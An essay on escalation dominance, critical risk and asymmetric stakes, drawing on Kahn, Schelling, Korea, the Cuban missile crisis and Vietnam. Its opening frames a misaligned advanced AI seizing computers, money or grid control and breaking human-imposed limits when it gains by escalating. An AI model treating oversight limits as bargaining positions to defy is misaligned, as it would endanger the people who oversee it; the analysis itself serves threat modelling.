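# Escalation dominance and asymmetric stakes in conflict between humans and advanced AI

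## How the power to escalate and the stakes decide limited conflicts

In Cold War strategy, a side has escalation dominance when it could raise a conflict to a more violent level and be markedly better off there than its opponent. Asymmetric stakes give an advantage to the side with more to lose by giving in, because it will accept more danger before it yields. Strategists developed both ideas to explain limited wars, in which each side leaves some weapons unused or some targets alone, and particularly how nuclear powers could threaten one another without destroying everything they were quarrelling over.

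The same ideas apply to advanced AI, meaning AI that can plan and act towards goals with power at least comparable to a state's. Suppose such a system were misaligned, so that its goals conflicted with those of the people responsible for it. It might seize some power, such as computers, money or control of part of an electricity grid, without being able to win everything, while people could hurt it but not destroy it. This would resemble a limited war, and whether it stayed limited would depend on who stood to gain by widening it. Likewise, the restrictions people place on an AI's actions, access, resources or continued operation hold only as long as the AI cannot do better by breaking them and daring people to respond.

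### Kahn's ladder and escalation dominance

Herman Kahn was a physicist and mathematician who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, before he founded the Hudson Institute. In *On Escalation* (1965), he described conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs. According to a July 1965 review in The New York Review of Books, the bottom rungs cover the ordinary tensions of cold war, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 reached only rung 9, "Dramatic Military Confrontation". Governments start evacuating their cities at rung 17 and are using atomic weapons sparingly by rung 21, so more than half the ladder lies above the first nuclear explosion. At rung 44, "Spasm or Insensate War", they fire everything.

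Kahn called the ladder a methodological device, a list of the options open to each side, and added that no path up it was inevitable. Wohlstetter (2010) reprints the passage from Kahn's books in *Herman Kahn*. Kahn also argued that either side could usually win by trying harder, provided the other did not match the effort. He concluded that fear of the other side reacting, or overreacting, does more to deter a step than the drawbacks of the step itself.

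Herman Kahn's definition of escalation dominance is narrower than the phrase suggests. *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy* (Miles, 2018) quotes his definition of it as a capacity that, "other things being equal", lets a side "enjoy marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder".

A side that is ahead on some rungs of the escalation ladder and behind on others gives its opponent a reason to change rungs. Miles, who worked on deterrence policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, gives the example of a war between the United States and Russia. If Russian leaders expected to lose the conventional fighting, they would have an incentive to move to limited nuclear use, where they could compete better. He therefore doesn't count superiority at only some levels as true dominance. Kahn eventually came close to the same position. In a book published in 1984,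 after his death, he wanted American forces strong enough that Soviet leaders would always prefer conciliation to further escalation. The older sense of dominance, which covers only a region of the ladder, is still more useful when opponents have very different means, since either may be far ahead in its ability to inflict one kind of harm and nearly unable to inflict another.

"Other things being equal" leaves out the will to fight. In *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, Fitzsimmons (2017) lists this first among his objections to building strategy on superiority. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might believe that their regime would not survive defeat, while the United States would be fighting for stability and the credibility of its promises to allies. An American president with better weapons at every level might still decline to use them. Miles concedes that an opponent who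 accepts risk may escalate anyway, gambling that the stronger side will give up before it has taken all the losses needed to win.

RAND's 2008 monograph *Dangerous Thresholds*, which Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues wrote for the US Air Force, is more sceptical still. It defines escalation dominance as the ability to escalate in ways that harm an adversary who either cannot escalate in return or would gain nothing by it. This is rare, because even very weak enemies usually have some option left, such as guerrilla war or sheltering behind their own civilians. Insurgents often hold the escalatory advantage over American troops because Americans are averse to killing large numbers of civilians. Dominance also coerces an adversary only if the adversary recognises it. NATO nearly achieved dominance in its 1999 air campaign against Serbia, but Belgrade recognised this only gradually,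 after air defences, NATO's bombing errors and hoped-for help from abroad had all failed to weaken the alliance.

The monograph also criticizes the ladder metaphor. Escalatory measures have no agreed order. For example, it is unclear whether the first conventional bombing of a city is more or less extreme than the first gas attack on a military target. The metaphor also leaves out accidental escalation, because states can stumble into wider wars but no one can fall up a ladder. The monograph instead compares escalation to climbing down a treacherous ravine. It defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist only in people's minds. In 1995, for example, NATO planners in Bosnia chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but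 Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

### Tacit limits and the Korean War

If thresholds are in the mind, two enemies can respect the same one only if each expects the other to see it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined how they manage this without negotiating. He began with people whose interests did not conflict, asking a sample of respondents, unscientific by his own account, to match a partner's choice without communicating. Asked to pick heads or tails, thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Asked to meet a stranger in New York with no place or hour arranged, more than half chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Of those who imagined parachuting into a mapped area and having to meet a partner, seven out of eight headed for its bridge. Schelling called such a solution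 a focal point. Each person picks it because it stands out and because he expects the other to expect him to pick it.

An obvious answer can attract both players even when their interests conflict. In games where the obvious answer favoured one player, the other often took it anyway, because no other answer was conspicuous enough for both to find. Obvious stopping points also help people halt a retreat. A bargainer who has demanded 60 per cent and comes down to 50 can hold firm there, but if he comes down to 49 his opponent will assume that he is still giving ground. Likewise, troops who fall back to a river can make a stand there because both sides expect them to.

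Schelling concluded from this that limits in war have to differ from the alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives each side no clear point at which to expect the other to stop. The main powers of the Second World War did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. "No gas" was a simple rule, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, with no means of settling them. Conventional and nuclear weapons also differ in kind, a distinction Kahn stresses in Wohlstetter's selection. He thought that no other line was both as clear and as low on the scale of violence, and that two or three uses of nuclear weapons might permanently erode it.

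Korea was Schelling's chief example of a war that stayed limited. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. An American-led United Nations force drove the invaders back and pushed into the North that October. China then sent in its own army, calling the soldiers "volunteers". By the end of November the United States was fighting China, a Soviet ally. The United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic weapons, but the war stayed on the peninsula.

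Both sides limited the war in similar ways. Washington kept its bombing south of the Yalu, the river on Korea's northern border, although Chinese armies drew their supplies from Manchuria on the far bank. It also used no atomic weapons. The communist side did not attack the bases in Japan that supplied the United Nations force. Stalin did send air units, which began fighting in November 1950, but he restricted them. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the pilots had orders to stay over Manchuria, guarding bases and bridges, and never to fly over ground that United Nations troops held, where a crash would have revealed that they were Soviet. They wore Chinese uniforms, flew aircraft with Chinese markings and were supposed to speak Korean over the radio, an order she plainly thought hopeless.

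The American restraint was conditional. According to an account on Korean War Online, the State Department wanted René Pleven, the French prime minister, to understand before his talks with President Truman in January 1951 that if large air attacks on United Nations troops came from Manchuria, the United States would bomb the bases used to launch them. The United States would also respond to a Chinese attack on American forces outside Korea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, agreed.

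The limits held partly because they were matched. Each army had a rear area that the enemy could reach but did not hit. As RAND observes, a side that crosses a threshold will generally expect its enemy to follow. American bombing of Manchuria would therefore have put Japan and the United Nations' supply lines at risk, and a Chinese or Soviet raid on those would have exposed Manchuria to attack. Any advantage from breaking the rule would have lasted only until the other side broke it too. Schelling also stressed that once a rule has gone, nobody can be sure of finding another in time to stop the war from spreading. A side may accept a limited defeat rather than take that risk.

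Each side also has to see that the other is holding back, and many Americans did not. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations force, wanted to carry the war to China, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951. Critics of a limited war commonly assume that the enemy is already doing his worst, so restraint only hurts their own side. The Diplomat's *Why the Korean War Remained Limited* (2016) credits the Joint Chiefs, in their testimony after the dismissal, with understanding that states limit the forces they commit because they need those forces elsewhere. The Chiefs were not neutral, and they may have shaded their testimony to keep a quarrel between soldiers and politicians from getting worse. But the Soviet orders support their main point by showing that Moscow was holding back a good deal.

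Korea's geography gave both sides obvious places to stop. Schelling pointed to the water on three sides, the river on the fourth, the 38th parallel that had divided North from South, and the peninsula's narrow "waist". An army could advance to the waist without seeming determined to go farther. The North Koreans and then the United Nations force crossed the parallel in 1950, and it became a limit only in 1951, after both sides had tried to gain more ground and failed. Schelling wrote that his theory shows where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, not how likely the sides are to reach one. Conspicuous lines like these, which an AI and its human opponents might largely lack, determine where a war could stop. Whether the two sides want to stop there depends on what each would gain by going on and how much danger it will accept to get it.

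### Critical risk

Strategists often model a crisis as a game of Chicken. In the version *Perfect Deterrence Theory* sets out, each state most prefers to win while the other backs down, followed by the status quo, backing down itself, and finally open conflict. A state that threatens conflict is therefore threatening to bring about its own worst outcome, so a rational opponent has little reason to believe it. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* objects that the usual account of the long Cold War peace has to treat leaders as rational when threats deter them but irrational when they make threats.

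Schelling answered this problem with what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government can take steps, such as putting forces on alert or sending troops into contested ground, that might lead to a catastrophe without anyone choosing it, through an accident, a false alarm or a panicking subordinate. The threat is believable because carrying it out requires only accepting some risk of disaster, which governments do, rather than choosing disaster outright. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models this idea. Two states dispute something that matters to both, but neither would launch a nuclear first strike to keep it from the other. They may fight over it with conventional forces, and the forces they use affect both who would win locally and how likely the war is to turn nuclear.

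Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, described a game of threats in a March 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which RAND later reprinted (Ellsberg, 1968). The victim can comply or resist, and if the victim resists, the threatener can accept the refusal or punish it. Punishing the victim usually harms the threatener too, so he needs a way to make the threat believable. He can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg remarked Hitler did by being irrational.

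All of this turns on how much risk a side will bear, and simple algebra gives the answer. Let W be the value to one side of prevailing, Y the value of yielding, and D the value of disaster. Let p be the chance that standing firm ends in disaster; otherwise the opponent gives way. Standing firm is then worth (1 − p)W + pD on average, and yielding is worth Y for certain. The side does better to stand firm as long as

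(1 − p)W + pD > Y, which rearranges to p < (W − Y)/(W − D).

The right-hand side of the inequality is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster at which a party still prefers standing firm. The numerator, W − Y, is the party's stakes, or the difference between prevailing and giving in. The denominator, W − D, is the difference between the best outcome and the worst.

Suppose two sides, A and B, both value victory at 100 (W) and disaster at 0 (D). Yielding would be tolerable for A, which values it at 60, but nearly ruinous for B, which values it at 20. A's critical risk, the highest chance of disaster it would accept rather than yield, is (100 − 60)/100, or 40 per cent, while B's is (100 − 20)/100, or 80 per cent. If the risk of disaster rises to 50 per cent, A would rather yield but B would not, and if B knows this, it has a reason to escalate.

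Suppose that A acquires an advantage higher up the ladder, perhaps a defence or a reserve of force, so that the worst case is less bad for it and its D rises from 0 to 50. Its critical risk becomes 40/50, or 80 per cent. A can now match B, even though it cares no more about the dispute than before. Dominance can also come from making disaster worse for the opponent. If B's D falls to −100, B's critical risk drops to 80/200, or 40 per cent.

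| Case | W | Y | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with low stakes | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| B, with high stakes | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| A, once disaster would cost it less | 100 | 60 | 50 | 80% |
| B, once disaster would cost it more | 100 | 20 | −100 | 40% |

Higher stakes raise a side's critical risk by lowering Y, which enlarges the numerator. Dominance raises it by increasing D, which shrinks the denominator. If A's D reached 60, disaster would be no worse for A than yielding, so its critical risk would be 100 per cent and no threat could make it yield.

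The two sides' critical risks, given as percentages, can be compared without comparing A's 60 with B's 20 directly. Those values measure each side's own preferences between gambles, on a scale with arbitrary end points, and stretching or shifting one side's scale doesn't change its critical risk.

With nuclear weapons, D is so low that both thresholds fall almost to zero. If D is −10,000, A will run a risk of about 0.4 per cent and B about 0.8 per cent. B can still outlast A, but only in a contest over very small risks. To catch up, A would have to halve its own loss in a catastrophe. Scholars of the Cuban missile crisis have long disputed whether such an advantage matters when the remaining half is still unbearable.

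A higher D can bring risks as well as gains in safety. Powell (2003) studied a national missile defence for the United States, a fairly direct attempt to raise D. He concluded that it would give Washington somewhat more freedom of action and make a hostile small nuclear state more likely to back down in a crisis, though only modestly unless the defence were very good. Unless it were extremely effective, it would also probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, even if Washington were not overconfident. The arithmetic above helps explain this, because A leaves the contest when the danger reaches 40 per cent if D is 0, but stays in until 80 per cent if D is 50.

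### Where the formula came from, and what it leaves out

The term "critical risk" comes from Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which he based on another of his 1959 lectures. He considered Soviet leaders deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike on the United States or wait. Waiting would bring peace if the Americans held off and the worst outcome if they attacked. The critical risk is how probable an American attack would have to look to the Soviet leaders before striking first became their better choice. In the letters used above, W is peace, D is being the victim of a first strike, and the safe alternative Y is striking first oneself. In *Conflict among nations*, which compares bargaining theory with the historical record at length, Snyder and Diesing (1977) applied the idea to diplomatic crises, where the safe alternative is to back down.

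The older version shows a danger that the crisis version leaves out. Ellsberg considered a plan to station vulnerable, fixed missiles in Europe. These would hardly have reduced what the Soviet Union could gain by a well-planned surprise attack, since its own missiles and bombers could destroy them, but they would have made an American first strike far more damaging to the Soviet side. This is the last row of the table, where the opponent's D falls and its critical risk falls with it. A dominant side wants this in a crisis where the opponent's only way out is to yield. But if the opponent can also get out by attacking first, the same move makes an attack more likely, because lowering D pushes an opponent towards whichever alternative it considers safest.

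The formula also assumes that each side knows the payoffs. A side can find its own threshold from its own values alone, but it needs the opponent's values too to know who will quit first. Both sides also need some idea of p. Kahn, quoted by Wohlstetter, admitted that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong". Ellsberg ended his lecture on blackmail by calling successful blackmail an art, because every payoff in it is a subjective estimate.

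*Causes of War*, a survey of formal models by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), distinguishes private information about preferences, such as how strongly a side wants to avoid fighting, from private information about military strength. If only preferences are hidden and neither side gains by striking first, every possible type of opponent would prefer a division in proportion to strength over war, and a mediator could propose it. If strength is hidden, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Strong parties must get more than weak ones, which gives weak parties a reason to pose as strong, and only a real risk of war deters them from doing so. On this account, uncertainty about who would dominate at the next level of escalation is harder to overcome through bargaining than uncertainty about who cares more.

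In her work on nuclear brinkmanship, the political psychologist Rose McDermott argues that leaders' emotions bring chance into a crisis in ways that cost-benefit calculations do not predict. The threshold itself may move during the crisis.

Finally, the formula treats each side as a single decision-maker. Ellsberg allowed that Soviet behaviour might be badly coordinated, or that subordinates might act without authority. Humans facing an AI would be less unified than the Soviet high command, because they would include many governments, and companies with their own interests. Baliga and Sjöström give an example from the Ohio valley in the 1750s. The British and French governments sent expeditions and built forts there to stake their claims, though neither wanted a war. Their forces clashed because local commanders acted in ways nobody in London or Paris had foreseen, and after that neither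 government found it possible to back down.

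## Cuba, 1962: did military superiority decide the missile crisis?

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building launch sites in Cuba for missiles that could carry nuclear warheads to American cities. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The United States had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba and many more nuclear weapons, but escalation dominance may not fully explain the outcome. Kennedy also made concessions, including one he kept secret, and in the last days of the crisis he was reluctant to use these superior forces. Scholars have argued ever since about which American advantage, if any, made Khrushchev give way.

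### The steps open to each side

Kennedy discussed his options with ExComm, a committee of senior advisers whose meetings he taped. His first inclination was to attack, and he closed the meeting on 16 October by telling them, "We're going to take out these missiles." *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional threats in nuclear crises, recounts that the committee instead settled on a naval blockade of Cuba, which the administration called a "quarantine", while the other services prepared an air strike and an invasion in case Khrushchev did not remove the missiles. By 27 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the sites within two days and invade within a week after that.

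| Step | Who had the advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Naval blockade of Cuba | United States | A clash at sea, while the missiles already in Cuba stayed there |
| Air strike on the missile sites | United States | Soviet reprisals in Cuba or elsewhere |
| Invasion of Cuba | United States, in conventional forces | Soviet use of battlefield nuclear weapons |
| Soviet seizure of West Berlin | Soviet Union | An American choice between losing the city and using nuclear weapons |
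| General nuclear war | United States, in numbers | The destruction of cities on both sides |

The United States could almost certainly have destroyed the missile sites and defeated the Soviet and Cuban forces on the island, but Kennedy worried more about what Khrushchev might do in West Berlin. The city was deep inside East Germany, and the surrounding Soviet forces could overwhelm its small Western garrison. Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs on 19 October that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviets would take Berlin by force and leave him no response except nuclear weapons, which he called "a hell of an alternative". Khrushchev could in principle offset the local American advantage in Cuba by moving the conflict to a place where Soviet forces were stronger.

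An invasion would also have been more dangerous than its supporters realised. Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons as well as the missiles aimed at American cities. Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official who sat on ExComm, favoured harsher action than Kennedy took. According to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a book on Nitze's career, we now know that such action would have led Soviet forces to use nuclear weapons against the Americans there. So the United States had its greatest conventional advantage in an invasion, but Soviet commanders could have responded to one with nuclear weapons.

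The United States had far more weapons for all-out nuclear war, the top rung of the escalation ladder. William Kaufmann, a political scientist advising Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, estimated that even after an all-out Soviet attack, including the missiles in Cuba, the United States would have at least 483 nuclear weapons left to fire back. The Soviet Union had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles in 1961. Still, its long-range forces and the missiles in Cuba could have destroyed some American cities. Kaufmann's estimate covered only the weapons left for retaliation, which would not have protected the people in those cities.

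Both leaders also had a lot to lose by giving in. Kennedy had warned publicly in September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba. If he accepted them a month later, allies would have reason to doubt his promises about Berlin, and voters would punish him. Although the Joint Chiefs disagreed, McNamara thought the missiles made no difference to the strategic balance. Much of what was at stake for Washington was therefore political. Khrushchev risked losing a new ally, a quick way of putting more warheads within range of the United States, and his standing among communist governments. But there was room for a deal because Kennedy's problem was the missiles themselves, and Khrushchev could give them up without giving up Cuba.

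### The settlement

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly added the condition that the United States remove its Jupiters, medium-range nuclear missiles stationed in Turkey. Many of Kennedy's advisers found a public trade unacceptable. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned that the American position would quickly collapse if Kennedy accepted one.

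Kennedy was more willing to make the trade. He expected that a strike on Cuba might bring a Soviet attack on Berlin or Turkey within days, and that the allies would then wish he had traded. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought Khrushchev might still settle for less, because he mainly wanted to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy took Thompson's advice and replied publicly to Khrushchev's first letter, which had narrower terms, while dealing with the Jupiters in private.

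Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 27 October. He offered the pledge not to invade and privately assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months. Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022), a post on an international relations blog, also includes the Jupiters in Italy in the deal. Robert Kennedy coupled the offer with a threat, telling Dobrynin that preparations for an attack were moving fast and that the generals were eager to fight.

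The Presidium, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, heard Dobrynin's report on 28 October. Oleg Troyanovsky, a Kremlin aide, recalled that the members asked him to read his notes on the report a second time and that the room grew more nervous. Soviet military intelligence had also heard that Kennedy would make a speech that morning, and the leaders feared he would use it to announce an attack. Khrushchev hurried to accept.

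Giving up the Jupiters was a small military loss for Kennedy, since he wanted them out of Turkey anyway. Openly trading away an ally's missiles under pressure would have hurt him much more politically, and keeping the trade secret spared him most of that damage. The secrecy also made the American victory look more complete than it was. Anyone who knew only the public terms would have concluded that the stronger side had got what it wanted in return for a promise not to invade Cuba.

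### Why did Khrushchev back down?

Historians and political scientists have offered three main explanations for why Khrushchev yielded. One is that a nuclear war would have been even worse for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Another is that American conventional forces could take Cuba whatever he did, so he had to choose between conceding and starting a larger war. The third is that the United States cared more than the Soviet Union did about missiles so close to the American coast. All three fit the outcome, so we can't tell from the Cuban crisis alone which is right.

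The earlier crises over Berlin help to separate them. In 1958 and again in 1961, Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin, where he had the conventional advantage. An American planning document accepted that if Soviet troops put up determined resistance around the city, the United States would send no more units and would have to go to general war. Khrushchev at first thought the Americans were bluffing. In April 1961 he told the columnist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start such a war over Berlin. After Kennedy publicly committed himself to the city in July, Khrushchev told Warsaw Pact leaders that the Americans might fight after all. He dropped the ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall.

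Local superiority had therefore failed in Berlin, though it may have worked in Cuba. *Threading the Needle* explains the difference by arguing that a state needs two things to coerce a nuclear opponent with conventional forces. The first is a way to win locally without crossing the thresholds most likely to provoke escalation. The second is a strong second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack, so that the opponent can't credibly threaten to answer a local defeat with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union met only the first condition in Berlin, while the United States met the second in Cuba and, more doubtfully, the first.

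The study lists thirteen demands in nuclear crises that states backed, at least in part, with the threat of a limited conventional victory. Five succeeded, and in all five the challenger met both conditions. Two crises between India and Pakistan ended differently although the nuclear balance was much the same, so that balance can't explain both results. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India retook several without crossing the line, and Pakistan agreed to withdraw its remaining forces. In 2001–02, after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, India mobilised more than 500,000 troops to make Pakistan act against militant groups. This time Indian forces had no good way to win a quick, limited victory, and Pakistan met few of the demands.

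The study covers only thirteen cases, and coding Cuba takes some judgement. The study calls the planned American attack "somewhat limited" because it would have stayed in the Caribbean but would have hit nuclear missiles. Kennedy doubted that he could keep the attack limited. The study also defines success by whether the target met the challenger's main demand, so Cuba counts as a success regardless of what Kennedy promised about the Jupiters.

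Berlin fits the stakes explanation too, since Khrushchev gave way once he believed that the Americans cared enough about the city to fight. But it is hard to measure how much each side cared. Observers can easily infer it from who backed down, which makes the explanation impossible to disprove. American stakes and American nuclear superiority could also each explain the outcome in both Berlin and Cuba, so we can't tell from these two crises which mattered more.

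On 23 October 1962, a Soviet official, Vasily Kuznetsov, suggested that Moscow answer an attack on Cuba by putting pressure on Berlin. Khrushchev told him to keep that kind of advice to himself, because he didn't want to get into a second predicament before he was out of the first. The Soviet conventional advantage in Berlin was of little use to him when the next step there was nuclear war. But Kennedy didn't know that Khrushchev had ruled the move out, and his fear of it made him more willing to trade away the Jupiter missiles, so Khrushchev gained some bargaining power from an option he never seriously meant to use.

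### Jervis's argument and the reply to it

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the classic case against the value of nuclear advantage in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). Before nuclear weapons, a country with the better army could protect its people by defeating the enemy's army. A nuclear power can't do this if enough of the enemy's weapons would survive to destroy its cities. Even if it does more damage than it suffers, its losses will outweigh any political gain. Jervis applied the same reasoning to lower levels of violence. A state winning a conventional war still has to worry that the war will turn nuclear, and the losing side can deliberately increase that danger. The outcome then depends on which side will run more risk, and that depends mainly on how much each side cares about the dispute.

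ExComm's deliberations partly support this. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traced the reasoning of key committee members and found that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of American policy choices. Kennedy was ready to accept a public trade on 27 October even though hundreds of American weapons would have survived a Soviet attack. He would hardly have considered the trade if a lead of that size had made him confident.

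The usual reply appeals to critical risk, the idea that a leader whose country would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a somewhat higher chance of one. Superiority would then matter even if no sane leader would choose such a war. It may also affect the two sides differently. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1985), found little evidence that American officials drew confidence from their larger arsenal, but some evidence that Soviet leaders felt their inferiority keenly. This would help explain why Khrushchev did not move against Berlin.

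Jervis could accept much of this and still doubt that the effect is large. How large it is became the subject of statistical work.

### Two studies that disagree

In January 2013 the journal International Organization published two studies that reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2014) counted them among the most widely discussed quantitative studies of the subject.

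*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examines crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Kroenig combines superiority and resolve, which scholars had often treated as rival explanations, by arguing that a larger arsenal helps a state win because it increases the risk the state is willing to run. His data cover fifty-two cases from twenty crises, with each pair of opponents counted twice, once from each side. He recorded which state had the larger arsenal and whether each achieved its basic goals. A later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve those goals.

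Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), studied more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. Targets complied with about a fifth of the threats made by nuclear states and nearly a third of those made by other states. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states. They argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking territory, and that using them as punishment would harm the challenger too much for the threat to be believable.

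The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they tested different things. Kroenig asked whether the better-armed of two nuclear states gets its way, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help a state get what it demands from any other state, including those without them. They also defined success differently. Suppose a nuclear state demands a city from a better-armed nuclear state, which refuses and keeps it. By Kroenig's definition the better-armed state may well have achieved its goals, but Sechser and Fuhrmann would count a failed nuclear threat. Both findings could be true if nuclear weapons help states keep what they have but don't help them take what they want.

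Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it looks. The two entries for each pair of opponents are not independent, since a victory for one usually rules out a victory for the other. A single crisis can also supply several pairs. The United States had the larger arsenal in many Cold War cases, but it also had more allies, more money and better conventional forces than most of its opponents. With so few crises, it is hard to separate the effect of its warheads from the effects of these other advantages.

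Both studies also have a selection problem, because states choose which crises to enter. A government that expects to lose a confrontation may concede before it starts, and the data won't include that concession. The remaining confrontations will then include an unusual number of opponents who had already decided to resist. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most studies have not dealt adequately with selection and that both camps have therefore drawn conclusions they can't support. If they are right, nuclear threats could be useful despite a low success rate, and a high rate could have causes other than superiority.

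Later tests have not settled the matter, though several count against a strong effect. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev took up Kroenig's question in *Survivability Not Superiority* and argued for survivability instead, meaning the ability of a state's weapons to survive an attack. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examined who starts crises, using several measures of the balance, and concluded that its findings weakened the case for seeking superiority. Logan (2022) reviewed the statistical literature in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* and found that the results still conflicted.

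Some of the conflicting findings may reflect real differences between crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, argues that different crises follow different logics, so results depend on which cases a researcher chooses and how they are coded. It also argues that the conventional balance matters more when leaders can control escalation. On that view, the US conventional advantage around Cuba would have mattered more on the first day of the blockade than on 27 October, when Kennedy had begun to doubt that he could keep an attack from escalating.

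### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

In older models of brinkmanship, each side raises the risk of disaster until one gives up, and military strength plays almost no part. Robert Powell objected in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) that the minor role of military strength was largely an assumption, and that it fit poorly with some actual crises. In his model, the challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force improves its chances in the fighting but also makes nuclear war more likely.

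A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the trade-off works. Let V be the value to the challenger of winning rather than yielding, and L its loss if the crisis ends in nuclear war. Suppose a blockade has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing nuclear war, and otherwise ends with the challenger yielding. An invasion has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing nuclear war. Compared with yielding at once, the blockade is worth 0.5V − 0.001L and the invasion 0.9V − 0.1L. The invasion is better only if

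0.4V > 0.099L, which means that L must be less than about 4V.

| Loss in a nuclear war (L) | Value of blockade | Value of invasion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6V | 0.494V | 0.3V | Blockade |
| 3V | 0.497V | 0.6V | Invasion |
| 100V | 0.4V | −9.1V | Blockade |
| 50V | 0.45V | −4.1V | Blockade |

In the first two rows, an advantage that halves the challenger's loss leads it to invade rather than blockade. In the last two, the advantage halves a much larger loss, but the challenger's choice stays the same. On this arithmetic, Jervis and his critics can both be right. Unequal damage affects how much risk leaders will accept, as the critics say, but it may not change what they do if the smaller loss is still ruinous.

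Powell's main result is that the more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve, the less military power the challenger uses. A determined defender may hold out as the danger grows, so a challenger who expects one has reason to start with a smaller, safer use of force. Kennedy's choice of a blockade over an immediate air strike fits this reasoning, although he also wanted to give diplomacy time.

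The model also clarifies the stability-instability paradox, the old idea that mutual nuclear deterrence can make smaller wars safer to fight. In Powell's version, if the risk of nuclear war rises sharply with the force a state uses, conflict at high levels of violence becomes less likely and conflict at lower levels more likely. A weaker defender can exploit this by raising the risk that a large attack on it leads to nuclear war, for instance by dispersing its nuclear weapons and letting junior commanders use them early. It would accept a greater chance of accidents to limit how much of its superior force the challenger dares to use.

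A stronger side can make its advantage useful again only by reducing the possible damage to a level it could bear, which is harder than staying ahead. Miles points out in discussing missile defence that the damage a country suffers depends on how many warheads get through, regardless of the balance between the two arsenals. If a defence had to stop 90 per cent of a minor power's missiles, it might have to stop 99 per cent of a major power's.

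The same holds for any contest in which the weaker side could lose every lesser fight and still ruin the stronger side. Superiority may gain the stronger side a lot, as it probably helped Kennedy get the missiles out of Cuba. But its leaders will hesitate to use their full force, and they may make concessions to get a settlement that their forces could in theory have imposed. Dominance matters more against an opponent that can't inflict ruin, although such an opponent sometimes wins, as North Vietnam did.

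## Vietnam: why the stronger side gave up

In March 1965 the United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam to save its government from communist North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, southern guerrillas backed by the North. The troops left in 1973, and in April 1975 North Vietnamese forces took Saigon, the southern capital. Studies of nuclear superiority, like those that followed the Cuban crisis, mostly concern opponents who could do each other terrible damage. North Vietnam could not attack American territory, yet it outlasted the United States. Political scientists disagree about whether the two sides' stakes, their strategies or the American aim best explains the outcome.

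### What the United States held back

In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's figure because a great power has commitments elsewhere. With allies included, this gives the United States an advantage of about 53 to 1. Few wars have been so unequal, although multiplying exaggerates the gap, since the American lead was about ten to one in both population and troops.

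American forces won nearly all the large battles. North Vietnam's leaders studied them and concluded that American firepower would destroy their regular units in almost any open fight. Their troops began attacking at such close range that the Americans could not call in aircraft or artillery, and the leaders put more of their resources into guerrilla war. In the Cold War examples, an outmatched side is tempted to climb the escalation ladder, but North Vietnam moved down it to the one level where American superiority counted for little.

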